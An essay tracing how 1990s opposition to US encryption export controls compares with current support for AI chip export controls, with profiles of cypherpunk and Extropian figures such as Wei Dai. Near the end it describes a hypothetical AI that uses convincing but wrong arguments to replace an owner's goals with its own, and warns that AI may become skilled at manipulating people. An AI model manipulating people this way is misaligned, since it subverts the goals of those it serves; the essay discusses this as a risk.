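# From opposing encryption export controls to supporting AI chip controls

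## The two disputes in outline

In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and files secret. Programmers, civil libertarians and software companies fought the restrictions until the government lifted most of them in January 2000. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many people who work on the risks of advanced AI support the chip restrictions, and some of them come from the circles that fought the encryption restrictions.

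Both disputes are about export controls, which are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users.

### Encryption and public keys

Encryption turns a readable message into one that looks like noise to anyone who lacks the key. The sender uses the key to scramble the message with a set procedure, and the receiver, who also has the key, runs the procedure backwards. The key is a long number stored as binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries every possible key. According to *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau's 2002 history of the controls, a well-designed cipher with a 56-bit key is 2^16, or about 65,000, times harder to crack than one with a 40-bit key. In 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit key in a month or so. For most of the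 1990s, officials used key length to decide what a company could freely sell abroad.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to communicate privately had to share a secret key in advance, which meant sending it by courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, explained why this could not work on a large computer network. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users would need almost half a million keys, and two strangers could not talk privately until a key arrived. They proposed giving each user two keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user and a secret key that is needed to decrypt it. The two keys are mathematically related, but computing the secret key from the public one would take impossibly long.

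Diffie and Hellman left largely open how to build such a system. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon provided an answer with a scheme called RSA, which *Scientific American* described in August 1977. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the three offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

### Why encryption counted as a munition

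Breaking enemy codes and keeping good ciphers from the enemy both helped the Allies in the Second World War, as Hellman conceded in a 1977 memo defending his right to publish. For decades after the war, hardly anyone but soldiers, spies and diplomats used cryptography, so it seemed natural to list it with weapons. The State Department drew up the list and relied mainly on the National Security Agency (NSA) for advice on cryptography. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, so it had an interest in keeping strong ciphers scarce.

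That classification made less sense once banks and linked computers needed the same protection. Officials could not tell military ciphers from civilian ones by inspecting them because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a system good enough for a billion-dollar funds transfer looks exactly like one good enough for a top-secret message.

By the 1990s, US officials had two aims in controlling encryption exports, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a longer study. A committee of the council, which advises the US government on science, had asked senior officials what they hoped to achieve. They wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though intelligence chiefs accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less and less. They also wanted to see and influence what companies were building, which they could do because every exporter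 had to ask them for permission. Diffie and Landau add that the export limits also weakened the encryption Americans could buy, because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product.

### Licences and the two lists

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular recipient for stated uses. It usually carries conditions, such as a ban on passing the item to another country. If the recipient breaks them, the government can prosecute, cut the recipient off from further American goods, or ask the recipient's own government to act. The National Research Council called these remedies "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", but noted that officials did use them.

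Two US departments divide the work. The State Department controls weapons and related items, which it names on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, through the Commerce Control List. In the mid-1990s the choice of list made a great difference to an exporter, as the National Research Council's comparison shows:

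| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Its "inherently military" character, whatever the buyer intends | Its performance |
| Time allowed for a decision | As long as necessary | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Very specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a barred country |
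| An equivalent is on sale abroad | Officials may ignore this | Officials must consider it |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

Encryption that kept messages secret began on the State Department's list, and its makers spent years trying to get it moved to the Commerce Department's list. AI chips have been on the Commerce list from the start. The Commerce office that runs that list freed most encryption for export in 2000 and now restricts AI chips. It was called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s and has been the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since 2002.

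### Why AI needs so many chips

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the model to predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The arithmetic is simple, nearly all multiplication and addition, but there is an enormous amount of it. People in the field call the computing power this requires "compute", and measure it by the number and speed of the chips or by the total operations performed.

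An AI chip is a processor, usually in a data centre, that does many such calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few quickly. A leading chip of the early 2020s performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run needed 10^26 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, one chip would take about 3,200 years. Ten thousand chips would take about four months if they were never idle, but in practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data. They must also exchange results constantly, so the operator packs them close together and joins them with very fast connections.

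The same chips then run the finished model for its users. A company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

### Three communities

The cypherpunks were activists and programmers who promoted strong encryption as a defence of privacy and liberty. Eric Hughes, Timothy May and John Gilmore founded the group in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992, and it operated mostly through a mailing list they started that year. Members argued about politics there, but they also wrote and distributed software, because they thought any government would find it hard to suppress a tool already in wide use. Most leaned libertarian, though they disagreed considerably about how far encryption would, or should, weaken the state.

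The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to lengthen human life and expand human abilities. Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed in the early 1990s. The movement was mostly libertarian, and its members expected more from inventors and markets than from regulators. Their interests included encryption, life extension, digital money and machine intelligence. Some people belonged to both lists.

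The AI safety community is larger and harder to define. It includes researchers, advocates, funders and institutes that try to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of very capable systems or people using them to build weapons. Some members work at the companies that make the models. Many in the community support export controls on AI chips, and some would add identity checks on people who rent computing power, location tracking for chips, or limits built into the chips. Others reject some or all of these measures. The community does not set the policy, and US officials justify the chip controls mainly on grounds of national security and competition with China.

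### Encryption, 1977 to 2000

The encryption controls loosened slowly, and officials gave ground in small steps before the large one at the end.

- 1977: The US government adopted a 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, for its own sensitive but unclassified information. In July Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that such papers might break arms-export law. Meyer gave only a home address but, as Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts, turned out to work for the NSA. Hellman presented the research in October anyway. The NSA then sought legal power over cryptographic research, failed to get it, and settled for a voluntary review of papers.
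- 1983 to 1990: The State Department, which had required an individual licence for every export of cryptography, began to allow some licences that covered many users. It also handed over to Commerce the products that verify users or data without hiding anything.
- 1992: The NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys.
- 1993: The Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an exportable encryption system for telephones. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of the decryption key so that the state can obtain it. In this case federal agencies would hold the keys. Industry and civil-liberties groups objected, and few customers bought it.
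- 1996: The National Research Council recommended looser controls. In November President Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, set the terms for moving commercial encryption to the Commerce list. They were not generous. He switched off the duty to consider whether foreign firms sold the same thing, and he gave the Justice Department a vote on the bodies that review licences. Commerce made the transfer on 30 December, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).
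- 1998: The United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. European support weakened after revelations about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications.
- 1999: A bill to relax the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would give way.
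- 14 January 2000: New rules let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length. They kept restrictions on sales of more specialised products to foreign governments, so this was a very large relaxation and not quite an abolition.

### AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The chip controls are much younger and have already changed direction more than once. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on such rules, sees a long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

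- 7 October 2022: BIS released the first rule, which covered advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. China was its main target.
- October 2023: BIS revised and widened the controls in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It also covered the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that training produces.
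- May 2025: After protests from industry and from allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the January rule.
- January 2026: BIS changed how it judges applications to sell certain chips to China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under one condition, printed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.
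- November 2026: BIS turned to rented chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports growing concern that China could use advanced American chips by renting time in data centres in Southeast Asia. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also formally withdrew most of the January 2025 framework.

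### The question

Three explanations could account for why people from a tradition that fought export controls on encryption would support them on AI chips. They may have changed their minds, in which case their reasons need examining. They may not have needed to, because the technology differs. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, while an advanced chip is a physical object that very few factories can make. Or most of today's supporters of chip controls may never have held the cypherpunk view, which would clear them of inconsistency but leave the old arguments unanswered. Different explanations can be true of different people, so it makes sense to start with what the opponents of encryption controls argued.

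## What cypherpunks and Extropians argued against encryption controls

Opponents of the encryption controls made six main arguments, and many people who accepted one rejected others. A software executive who wanted to sell abroad usually didn't object to tax collection, but Timothy May, the most prolific of the cypherpunks' founders, hoped encryption would make taxes hard to collect. The arguments also rest on different premises, so a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

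May wrote the fullest statements of these arguments. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1988) predicted that people would soon trade and talk over networks without anyone learning their legal names. He handed out the text at two conferences that year and read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992, though he told the Extropians' mailing list that he had written it in an hour. In *The Cyphernomicon*, a very long set of questions and answers, May (1994) wrote that the cypherpunks had no agreed mission, but he thought most members believed that the government should not snoop on people's affairs, that protecting a conversation is a basic right, and that people might have to secure such rights through technology because the law would not.

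### 1. Controls will fail

According to the futility argument, a control will fail because the controlled thing spreads anyway, so it restricts only law-abiding people. In 1988, May predicted that another ten years of faster computers and networks would make his methods "essentially unstoppable". Hughes argued in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993 that controls would fail because nobody can destroy software once copies have spread widely, and a country's law against cryptography applies only within its borders.

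May (1994), in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, developed the argument in more detail. He described a network of computers joined by links, each computer or link being transparent if outsiders such as the police could see into it and opaque if they could not. If a government makes every link transparent but lets people keep opaque computers, users can encrypt messages on their own machines before sending them, and anyone watching the links sees only noise. The links are then effectively opaque too. To prevent this, the government would also have to see into nearly all the computers, including those in other countries. May thought that would take draconian limits on access to computers, and that disconnecting from the network would do any country too much harm. But he did not rule such limits out, and wrote in the *Cyphernomicon* that police-state measures might still come.

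Software companies relied on a more modest claim, which trade officials call foreign availability. If a buyer in Germany can get an equivalent product from a Swiss or Israeli firm, an American export ban changes who makes the sale but not how well the buyer is protected. This argument depends on the foreign products being equivalent and easy to get, but not on any prediction about the future of the state.

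Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, disputed both claims before a Senate committee in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (Freeh, 1996). He conceded that buyers could find some strong products overseas, but said these were not ubiquitous and that foreign firms had not yet built them into basic operating systems and applications. He also denied that a policy had to stop every criminal to be worth having. He preferred key escrow, and argued that if most of the world adopted escrowed products that would not work with other kinds, criminals would end up using them too, because criminals also have to deal with banks and other legitimate organisations.

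That is a good reply to the claim that a control is useless if some people can evade it. The officials who spoke to the National Research Council claimed only to be gaining time, and a government can gain time by restricting an easily copied program if most people never bother to obtain it. John Gilmore, another of the cypherpunks' founders, underestimated how far people's use of encryption would lag behind its availability. In a 1995 remark preserved by Elon University, he expected the Internet of 1998 to provide automatic and fully private communication, but most traffic that year still travelled unencrypted. Freeh's plan, however, depended on foreign governments and customers adopting escrow, which he could not make them do.

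### 2. Code is speech

People who wanted to regulate encryption often compared it to cars, radio or guns. In the *Cyphernomicon*, May called the comparison with guns especially dangerous and compared encryption to speech instead. People may speak to friends in Latvian even if the police cannot understand them, and encrypting a message is likewise a way of speaking that eavesdroppers cannot understand. May argued that encryption should therefore no more need a "speech permit" than speaking Latvian does, but allowed that people might reasonably see coded messages differently in a real war.

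While May's argument protects people who send messages, lawyers developed one to protect people who write the programs. Programmers write software as source code, a text of instructions that people can read and a computer translates into a form it can run. If source code is speech, a rule that makes its author get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint, or censorship in advance, which American courts almost never allow. Shari Steele, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that Gilmore had helped to found, made this argument to the National Research Council's committee. In *Speech before the National Research Council*, Steele (1995) identified two faults in the State Department's rules: the standards for granting a licence were too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions, and an author who was refused had no prompt way to reach a judge. Officials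 had told one doctoral student in mathematics to register as an arms dealer before posting an encryption algorithm.

The officials' own practice helped her case. The National Research Council found that when they moved a software product from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, they usually moved only the machine-readable version. They kept the source code, the version that people read and write, under the stricter rules of the Munitions List because a buyer could modify it more easily. In 1994 Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook that contained complete programs. Officials said yes. He then asked about a diskette with the same programs, and they ruled that the diskette was a defence article and needed a licence.

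Officials could reply that code on a diskette can be run in seconds and code in a book cannot. They could say they were controlling what the code does, not what it expresses. Whether code's function can be separated from its expression became the central issue in the courts.

### 3. Privacy is a condition of liberty

Hughes opened his manifesto by claiming that an open society in the electronic age needs privacy, which he defined as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He distinguished privacy from secrecy. Someone who buys a magazine with cash has nothing to hide, but the shop doesn't need to know the buyer's name. Electronic transactions tend to reveal it. Hughes concluded that people would need encryption to protect what they say and anonymous systems to hide their identities.

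Hughes opposed trying to get the same protection through laws against misusing personal information, because such laws restrict what other people may say. The programmer Hal Finney opposed them for more practical reasons in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1993. He argued that the government enforces its existing laws badly, tends to exempt itself from them, and would have to police a great deal of private conduct. He preferred tools devised by the cryptographer David Chaum, including a way to send mail that nobody can trace. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, like envelopes inside envelopes, and passes it through a chain of relay computers. Each relay can open only its own layer, which reveals the next address. As long as one relay is honest, nobody can connect the sender to the recipient. Finney also described a form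 of electronic cash meant to give buyers the same protection.

Gilmore (1991) gave a deeper reason for wanting all this in *The Private and Open Society*, a speech he delivered that March, before the cypherpunks existed. He called privacy a means to tolerance, because neighbours and governments cannot persecute people for a difference they do not know about.

None of the three spent long on court-ordered searches. American judges could authorise police to search a drawer or tap a phone line, and Freeh complained that strong encryption left officers with a valid warrant and a file they could not read. Gilmore wanted people to be accountable to those they deal with, though not to the public at large, and admitted that he did not know how such a society would enforce just laws or collect taxes. Hughes pointed out that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate. Someone who has the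 only encryption program has nobody to exchange encrypted messages with. An export rule that discouraged companies from putting encryption in ordinary products therefore made private communication harder for every user, including people who could legally encrypt anything they liked at home.

### 4. Governments cannot be trusted with the power

Gilmore argued that lawmakers must assume that bad people, even criminals, will run the government at least part of the time. He had heard that European telephone companies kept no record of calls partly because the Nazis had used such records to track down opponents. American officials had used census data to round up Japanese-Americans. Rules about how officials may use information work only under a good government, and a bad government that came later would still have the files. He therefore wanted a society that never collected the information,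 and he wanted this guaranteed with "physics and mathematics, not with laws". Evidence that the FBI of 1991 respected warrants does not rebut this argument, because Gilmore was worried about a later government.

Others feared that a small control would lead to larger ones. In June 1994 Sandy Sandfort, whom May quotes in the *Cyphernomicon*, predicted three steps: Clipper, the government's escrowed encryption system, would become the standard; officials would ban all other encryption on the ground that criminals were avoiding Clipper; and they would monitor messages at random to catch people who disobeyed. Clipper never became the standard, but officials tried the second step anyway. McCullagh's *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls* reports that law-enforcement agents told a Senate panel in September 1997 that all encryption sold or distributed in the United States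 must have an escrow feature, "like an airbag in a car". Congress did not pass such a law.

Daniel Bernstein, the doctoral student Steele had mentioned, made a narrower complaint about executive discretion. He objected that Congress passes broad export and emergency laws and the executive branch "exploits those laws to make up its own rules". The record partly supports him. The National Research Council reported that the State Department set the detailed conditions for quick approval of mass-market software in its own newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

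The Extropians also doubted that officials could know enough to direct a complex system. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) rejected coercion even for "the good of the whole" and argued that no group of experts can understand and control something as complex as an economy. More wrote that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect. The *Principles* do not mention encryption, so applying them to export licences is an inference, but the argument readily extends to an official who decides how strong a foreign bank's encryption should be. More also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that nobody used caution as a reason to stifle them. An Extropian could therefore worry about a dangerous technology, but would find it harder to reconcile the *Principles* with putting a licensing office in charge of it.

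### 5. Export limits weaken security for everyone

This argument rests on companies' reluctance to maintain separate domestic and export versions, which meant that export limits also restricted what they sold at home. Gilmore said that makers of mainframe computers had left security out because they could not export it. He also said that IBM had put the Data Encryption Standard into a whole new line of computers, intending to sell that feature only in the United States. According to Gilmore, the NSA threatened to delay IBM's other exports with red tape, and IBM took the encryption out. He gave no source for the IBM story.

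Banks had a similar complaint. They wanted to use triple-DES, which applies the government's own cipher three times. The NSA rebuffed them without explaining why, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*.

This argument doesn't require distrust of the government, and it persuaded some of the least radical people in the dispute. The National Research Council concluded that national policy should promote the widespread use of cryptography, because government agencies and the nation as a whole needed protection as much as individuals and businesses did. The argument also caused conflict inside the NSA, which has to protect American communications as well as read foreign ones. In the *Cyphernomicon*, May listed the "feud" between those two halves of the agency among the reasons a ban might fail.

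### 6. American companies lose business

Industry representatives argued in July 1997 that export restrictions would merely increase the sales of foreign companies, because foreign customers who wanted strong encryption would buy it elsewhere if American firms could not supply it. Del Torto (1997) forwarded the Reuters report of their comments to the cypherpunks. The National Research Council had already concluded, according to Tech Monitor, that the controls were damaging the American information technology industry and should be relaxed as quickly as possible.

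The argument depends on foreign availability, because companies lose sales only if customers can buy encryption elsewhere. It also supports a much weaker conclusion than arguments 3 and 4 do. Permission to export its own product would satisfy a company, even if the licensing office stayed open and other people's software stayed on the list. Freeh answered that commercial interests had crowded out public safety in the debate. He added that several close allies feared a flood of unbreakable American products and that other countries might respond with import controls.

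### What May was willing to accept

Most opponents treated crime as a drawback of privacy, usually a small one. May was unusual in describing the crimes himself. In the manifesto, he wrote that many of the state's objections "will be valid". He predicted that people would trade national secrets and stolen goods, that anonymous markets would allow extortion and assassination, and that this would not stop the technology from spreading. In the 1994 paper, he explained why contract killing might become easier: police catch buyers and sellers by posing as one or the other at a meeting, and anonymous payment removes the need to meet.

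May then asked whether the change was a good thing and answered "Mostly yes". He reasoned that states had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he found it hard to imagine contract killers coming close. But the comparison should be between how much encryption would change each total, and May offered little reason to think that it would have stopped Stalin or Mao. He conceded that nobody could speak accurately about the numbers, and added that since people probably had no choice about crypto anarchy, he preferred to look on the bright side. If that is so, his case rests on argument 1 and the moral comparison hardly matters. Some of May's acquaintances doubted that the outcome was settled. They objected to his discussing these ideas at all, because a government that heard about them might act in time.

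May also wrote that two motives drew people to the list, personal privacy and the wish to shrink the state's power to coerce and tax, and he believed the second was the main one. Other members disagreed. Perry Metzger, himself an anarchist, said that most people associated with the cypherpunks were not anarchists and that many were openly hostile to anarchism. Someone can accept Argument 3 without sharing May's view of taxes, let alone his view of assassination markets.

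### The government's case

Freeh said repeatedly that he favoured strong encryption for commerce and private life, but he objected to encryption that only the user could open. He worried even more about ordinary searches than about wiretaps, because police use wiretaps sparingly but seize computers and files every day. In a kidnapping, he argued, they might need to read a file quickly to save a life. He thought key escrow preserved the long-standing arrangement in which people have privacy until a judge decides otherwise.

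Freeh gave the Senate four examples in July 1996. The spy Aldrich Ames had received instructions from his Soviet handlers to encrypt computer files. A suspect in a child pornography case had encrypted images. Some anti-government militias were recommending encryption to their members. In a large drug case, a suspect's telephone scrambler had frustrated a court-ordered wiretap. The last example was the only one in which Freeh said that encryption had defeated the investigators, so his argument in 1996 was mainly a forecast. The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* (2000) reports that in February 2000 he told a Senate subcommittee that FBI technicians had failed to decrypt files in fifty-three cases the previous year. He was still asking for access to keys, a month after the government had lifted most of the export controls.

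The intelligence agencies had a separate interest. An FBI agent with a warrant can order a suspect in the United States to hand over a computer, but an NSA analyst usually has only the intercepted signal. Escrow would not have helped the NSA much, since few foreign governments would use a system whose keys were in American hands. The NSA benefited from keeping most foreign traffic weakly protected for as long as possible, and export controls served that purpose better than they served Freeh's.

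### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It gave anyone with a personal computer public-key encryption that no government was known to be able to break. Other people put it on the Internet, and copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and a grand jury in San Jose also investigated.

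Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him and gave no reason. No court decided whether posting a program on the Internet counts as exporting it. The decision not to charge him annoyed some supporters of export controls. Decius (1996), in *NRC crypto breifing*, quotes an audience member who demanded to know why the State Department had failed to prosecute, since PGP was "military strength, and it's out there!"

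Karn had shown that the rules treated a book differently from a diskette, and Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a printed book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program from them. By then the Commerce Department's rules did not control printed source code, though officials had reserved the option of controlling text that a scanner could read. The episode supports argument 1 about as well as a single case can, because it shows that a determined group could legally get strong encryption out of the country. But doing so took a lot of work, and most companies that wanted to sell software abroad applied for a licence or shipped a weaker product.

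### *Bernstein v. United States*

Bernstein had written an encryption system called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with the source code. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's support. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in December that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department later that month. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against the Commerce rules as well.

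On 6 May 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals panel agreed with her. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what to license, and gave authors no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. Steele had named both faults four years earlier. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and so closer to conduct than to speech.

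The victory was narrower than its reputation suggests. The majority stressed that they were not calling all software speech, and they did not rule on the finished, machine-readable programs that companies sell. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. Bernstein, representing himself, challenged the new rules too. In October 2003 the judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat". The Sixth Circuit set a more durable precedent in April 2000, after the controls had already gone, when it held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

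### Why the controls fell

The administration hoped to strike a bargain with industry through the 1996 transfer to Commerce. American Banker reports that on 12 July of that year, Vice President Gore said looser export rules depended on companies accepting key escrow. The new rules accordingly gave better terms to companies that promised to build in access to keys. Patel's April ruling may have encouraged the transfer, because the Munitions List allowed no judicial review. Her ruling against the licensing rules came three weeks after President Clinton signed the order, so it cannot have prompted the transfer.

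The relaxation of January 2000 has at least four possible causes, and they did not contribute equally.

Industry lobbying best explains the change. Gore, by then a presidential candidate, announced it while the House bill was advancing, before Congress could force it. The new rules freed the retail sales that companies cared about. They kept restrictions on specialised sales to foreign governments, and those restrictions mattered to the NSA but much less to most software firms. Someone persuaded by argument 3 or 4 would have written different rules.

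American companies could credibly lobby over lost sales because foreign companies were selling encryption products. The administration knew that its controls would work only if other exporting countries had similar ones, and the limit it had won from them in 1998 was losing European support a year later. Freeh was probably right in 1996 that foreign encryption was not yet everywhere, but his point became less useful every year that foreign firms had the market to themselves.

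The courts had a smaller effect, mostly on the rules for source code. When Gore made his announcement on 16 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's ruling was four months old and still in force, so government lawyers had good reason to expect trouble. But a ruling about scientists' source code could not have forced the government to free the sale of finished products. Its influence is easier to see in a separate provision of the 2000 rules, which let people post publicly available source code on the Internet if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

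The activists' influence is the hardest to assess. They had little to do with the votes in Congress, and many despised that kind of work. May described a "rejectionist" attitude on the list, and after the EFF helped draft a wiretapping bill, he was ashamed of having belonged to it. But activists wrote and spread the free programs that made the controls look foolish, and the EFF backed the lawsuit. Activists also helped defeat Clipper, the administration's best hope of a compromise. Without them, the government might have offered export freedom in exchange for key escrow in about 1996, and industry might have accepted.

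The National Research Council's report of May 1996 also mattered, because its committee had no stake in crypto anarchy. In *NRC Cryptography Report*, Gilmore (1996) posted the report's recommendations to the cypherpunks' list the day it appeared. The council advised that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government should relax export controls progressively without eliminating them. The government did something close to this in 2000. It gave way on arguments 5 and 6 and on the foreign-availability half of argument 1. It never accepted that code is speech or that officials should not have the power to license it, and the Commerce Department kept that power.

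## Mailing-list members who later wrote about AI risk

Anyone who opposed encryption controls in the 1990s and now supports AI controls probably left writing from before and after the change. Ten well-known members of the two mailing lists make a reasonable test, and their later views differ widely.

| Member | Known list | Later position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Both | Wants a pause, perhaps of several decades |
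| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians | Wants a treaty banning superhuman AI |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropians | Warned of the risk early, but also fears a permanent ban |
| Anders Sandberg | Extropians | Studied the risk with Bostrom at Oxford |
| Nick Szabo | Both | Preferred to work on computer security and law |
| Mark S. Miller | Extropians | Prefers secure software and many competing AIs |
| Robin Hanson | Extropians | Prefers legal liability |
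| Max More | Extropians | Stresses the cost of going without advanced AI |
| Perry Metzger | Both | Chairs a group that opposes AI regulation |
| Hal Finney | Both | Died in 2014, eight years before the chip controls |

These ten are famous, and most of them are included here because they wrote about AI, so they cannot show how common any position was among the mailing lists' members. The cypherpunks' list had about 700 subscribers in 1994. Many members of both lists went on to things other than AI. Wikipedia's list of notable Extropians, reproduced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, includes Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks.

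The archives also have gaps. The Extropians' list began as a private list for paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts elsewhere, and nobody archived its early days. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of a great library. For the cypherpunks, cryptoanarchy.wiki's *Cypherpunks Mailing List Archive* has posts from 1992 to early 1999 but nothing from 2000 to 2013, the years in which AI risk became a field of research. A member who changed position on the list in 2005 may have left no trace. Still, a single clear case is enough to prove that a change of mind happened, or that it was not universal.

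### Wei Dai

Dai is a computer engineer who worried about AI before he was a cypherpunk. Shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a hostile superintelligence called the Blight overruns civilisations, he started writing Crypto++, a free library of encryption code for other programmers to use. Dai (2012), in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, explained that he had wanted to improve people's defences against something like the Blight, and that studying cryptography then led him to the cypherpunks.

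Dai also took up the cypherpunks' politics. His January 1995 post to the list, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Dai, 1995), discussed how the galactic anarchy in the novel of that name might work and why it would need organisations to arbitrate disputes. A month later, in *law vs technology* (Dai, 1995), he assumed most cypherpunks believed that every government sooner or later tries to reduce its subjects' freedom, that cypherpunks should therefore develop technology that would "make it impossible for the government to succeed", and that lobbying was useful only to delay a crackdown until the tools had spread.

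Dai also argued that even readers who did not share that view of government would do more good by learning cryptography and writing tools, because groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation already had many people trying to influence Congress.

In September 1997, the same month that law-enforcement agents asked the Senate for compulsory key escrow, Wei Dai posted a message called "sooner or later". According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he assumed in it that a ban on encryption was inevitable and explored why cypherpunks might prefer it to come early.

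In November 1998 Dai announced b-money, a design for electronic money in which pseudonymous participants, rather than a bank, keep the accounts. The paper that introduced Bitcoin later cited it. Dai opened the proposal by saying he was fascinated by May's crypto-anarchy, and closed it with the hope of making crypto-anarchy "a practical as well as theoretical possibility" (quoted in jc123, 2014, *Dai/Nakamoto emails*).

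Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai* records that when LessWrong readers asked Dai why he had never built b-money, he said that the design was incomplete and that he was already "somewhat disillusioned with cryptoanarchy" when he finished writing it up. The document alone would give the impression that he still believed in it. His answer dates his change of mind to about 1998, when the government still restricted encryption exports and nobody was restricting AI chips, so he did not change his mind to justify chip controls. He did not say that AI was the reason.

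By July 2012 Dai had also given up on security as the answer to AI. The first of his two reasons in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* was that attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. A cipher's designer can stay ahead of attackers by lengthening the key, which takes little extra computation. But the rest of a computer system has thousands of places to make a mistake, and an attacker needs to find only one. Dai noted that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, two programs whose purpose is security, had contained flaws that exposed the machines running them. Two years later researchers found a much worse flaw in OpenSSL, Heartbleed.

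His second reason was that nobody can define security without referring to goals. Suppose someone lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI persuades them to replace their goals with its own, using an extremely convincing but wrong argument. It would be odd to call the owner's property secure, even though nobody has broken in. An AI might do the same to the owner's robot servants, which would still believe they were loyal. Dai concluded that solving security in general was about as hard as building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are reliably good for people.

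The first reason undermines the cypherpunks' 1995 strategy of beating a government by writing programs. They could hope to succeed because encryption, unusually, gives the defender a huge advantage. Better ciphers would not stop a hostile AI that could attack in other ways. Dai did not conclude in 2012 that governments should step in, but someone who has lost faith in purely technical protection has less reason to rule out political protection.

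Wei Dai now wants a long pause in AI development, and says in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that it should begin immediately. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that some of the problems AI raises may be impossible to solve without a pause of several decades. One is AI welfare, which may depend on understanding consciousness. Companies train AI most easily where they have a lot of data or quick, cheap feedback. Philosophy and long-term strategy have neither, so Dai expects AI to become very good at coding and at manipulating people while remaining poor at judging what is worth doing. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from June 2026, discusses the same worry.

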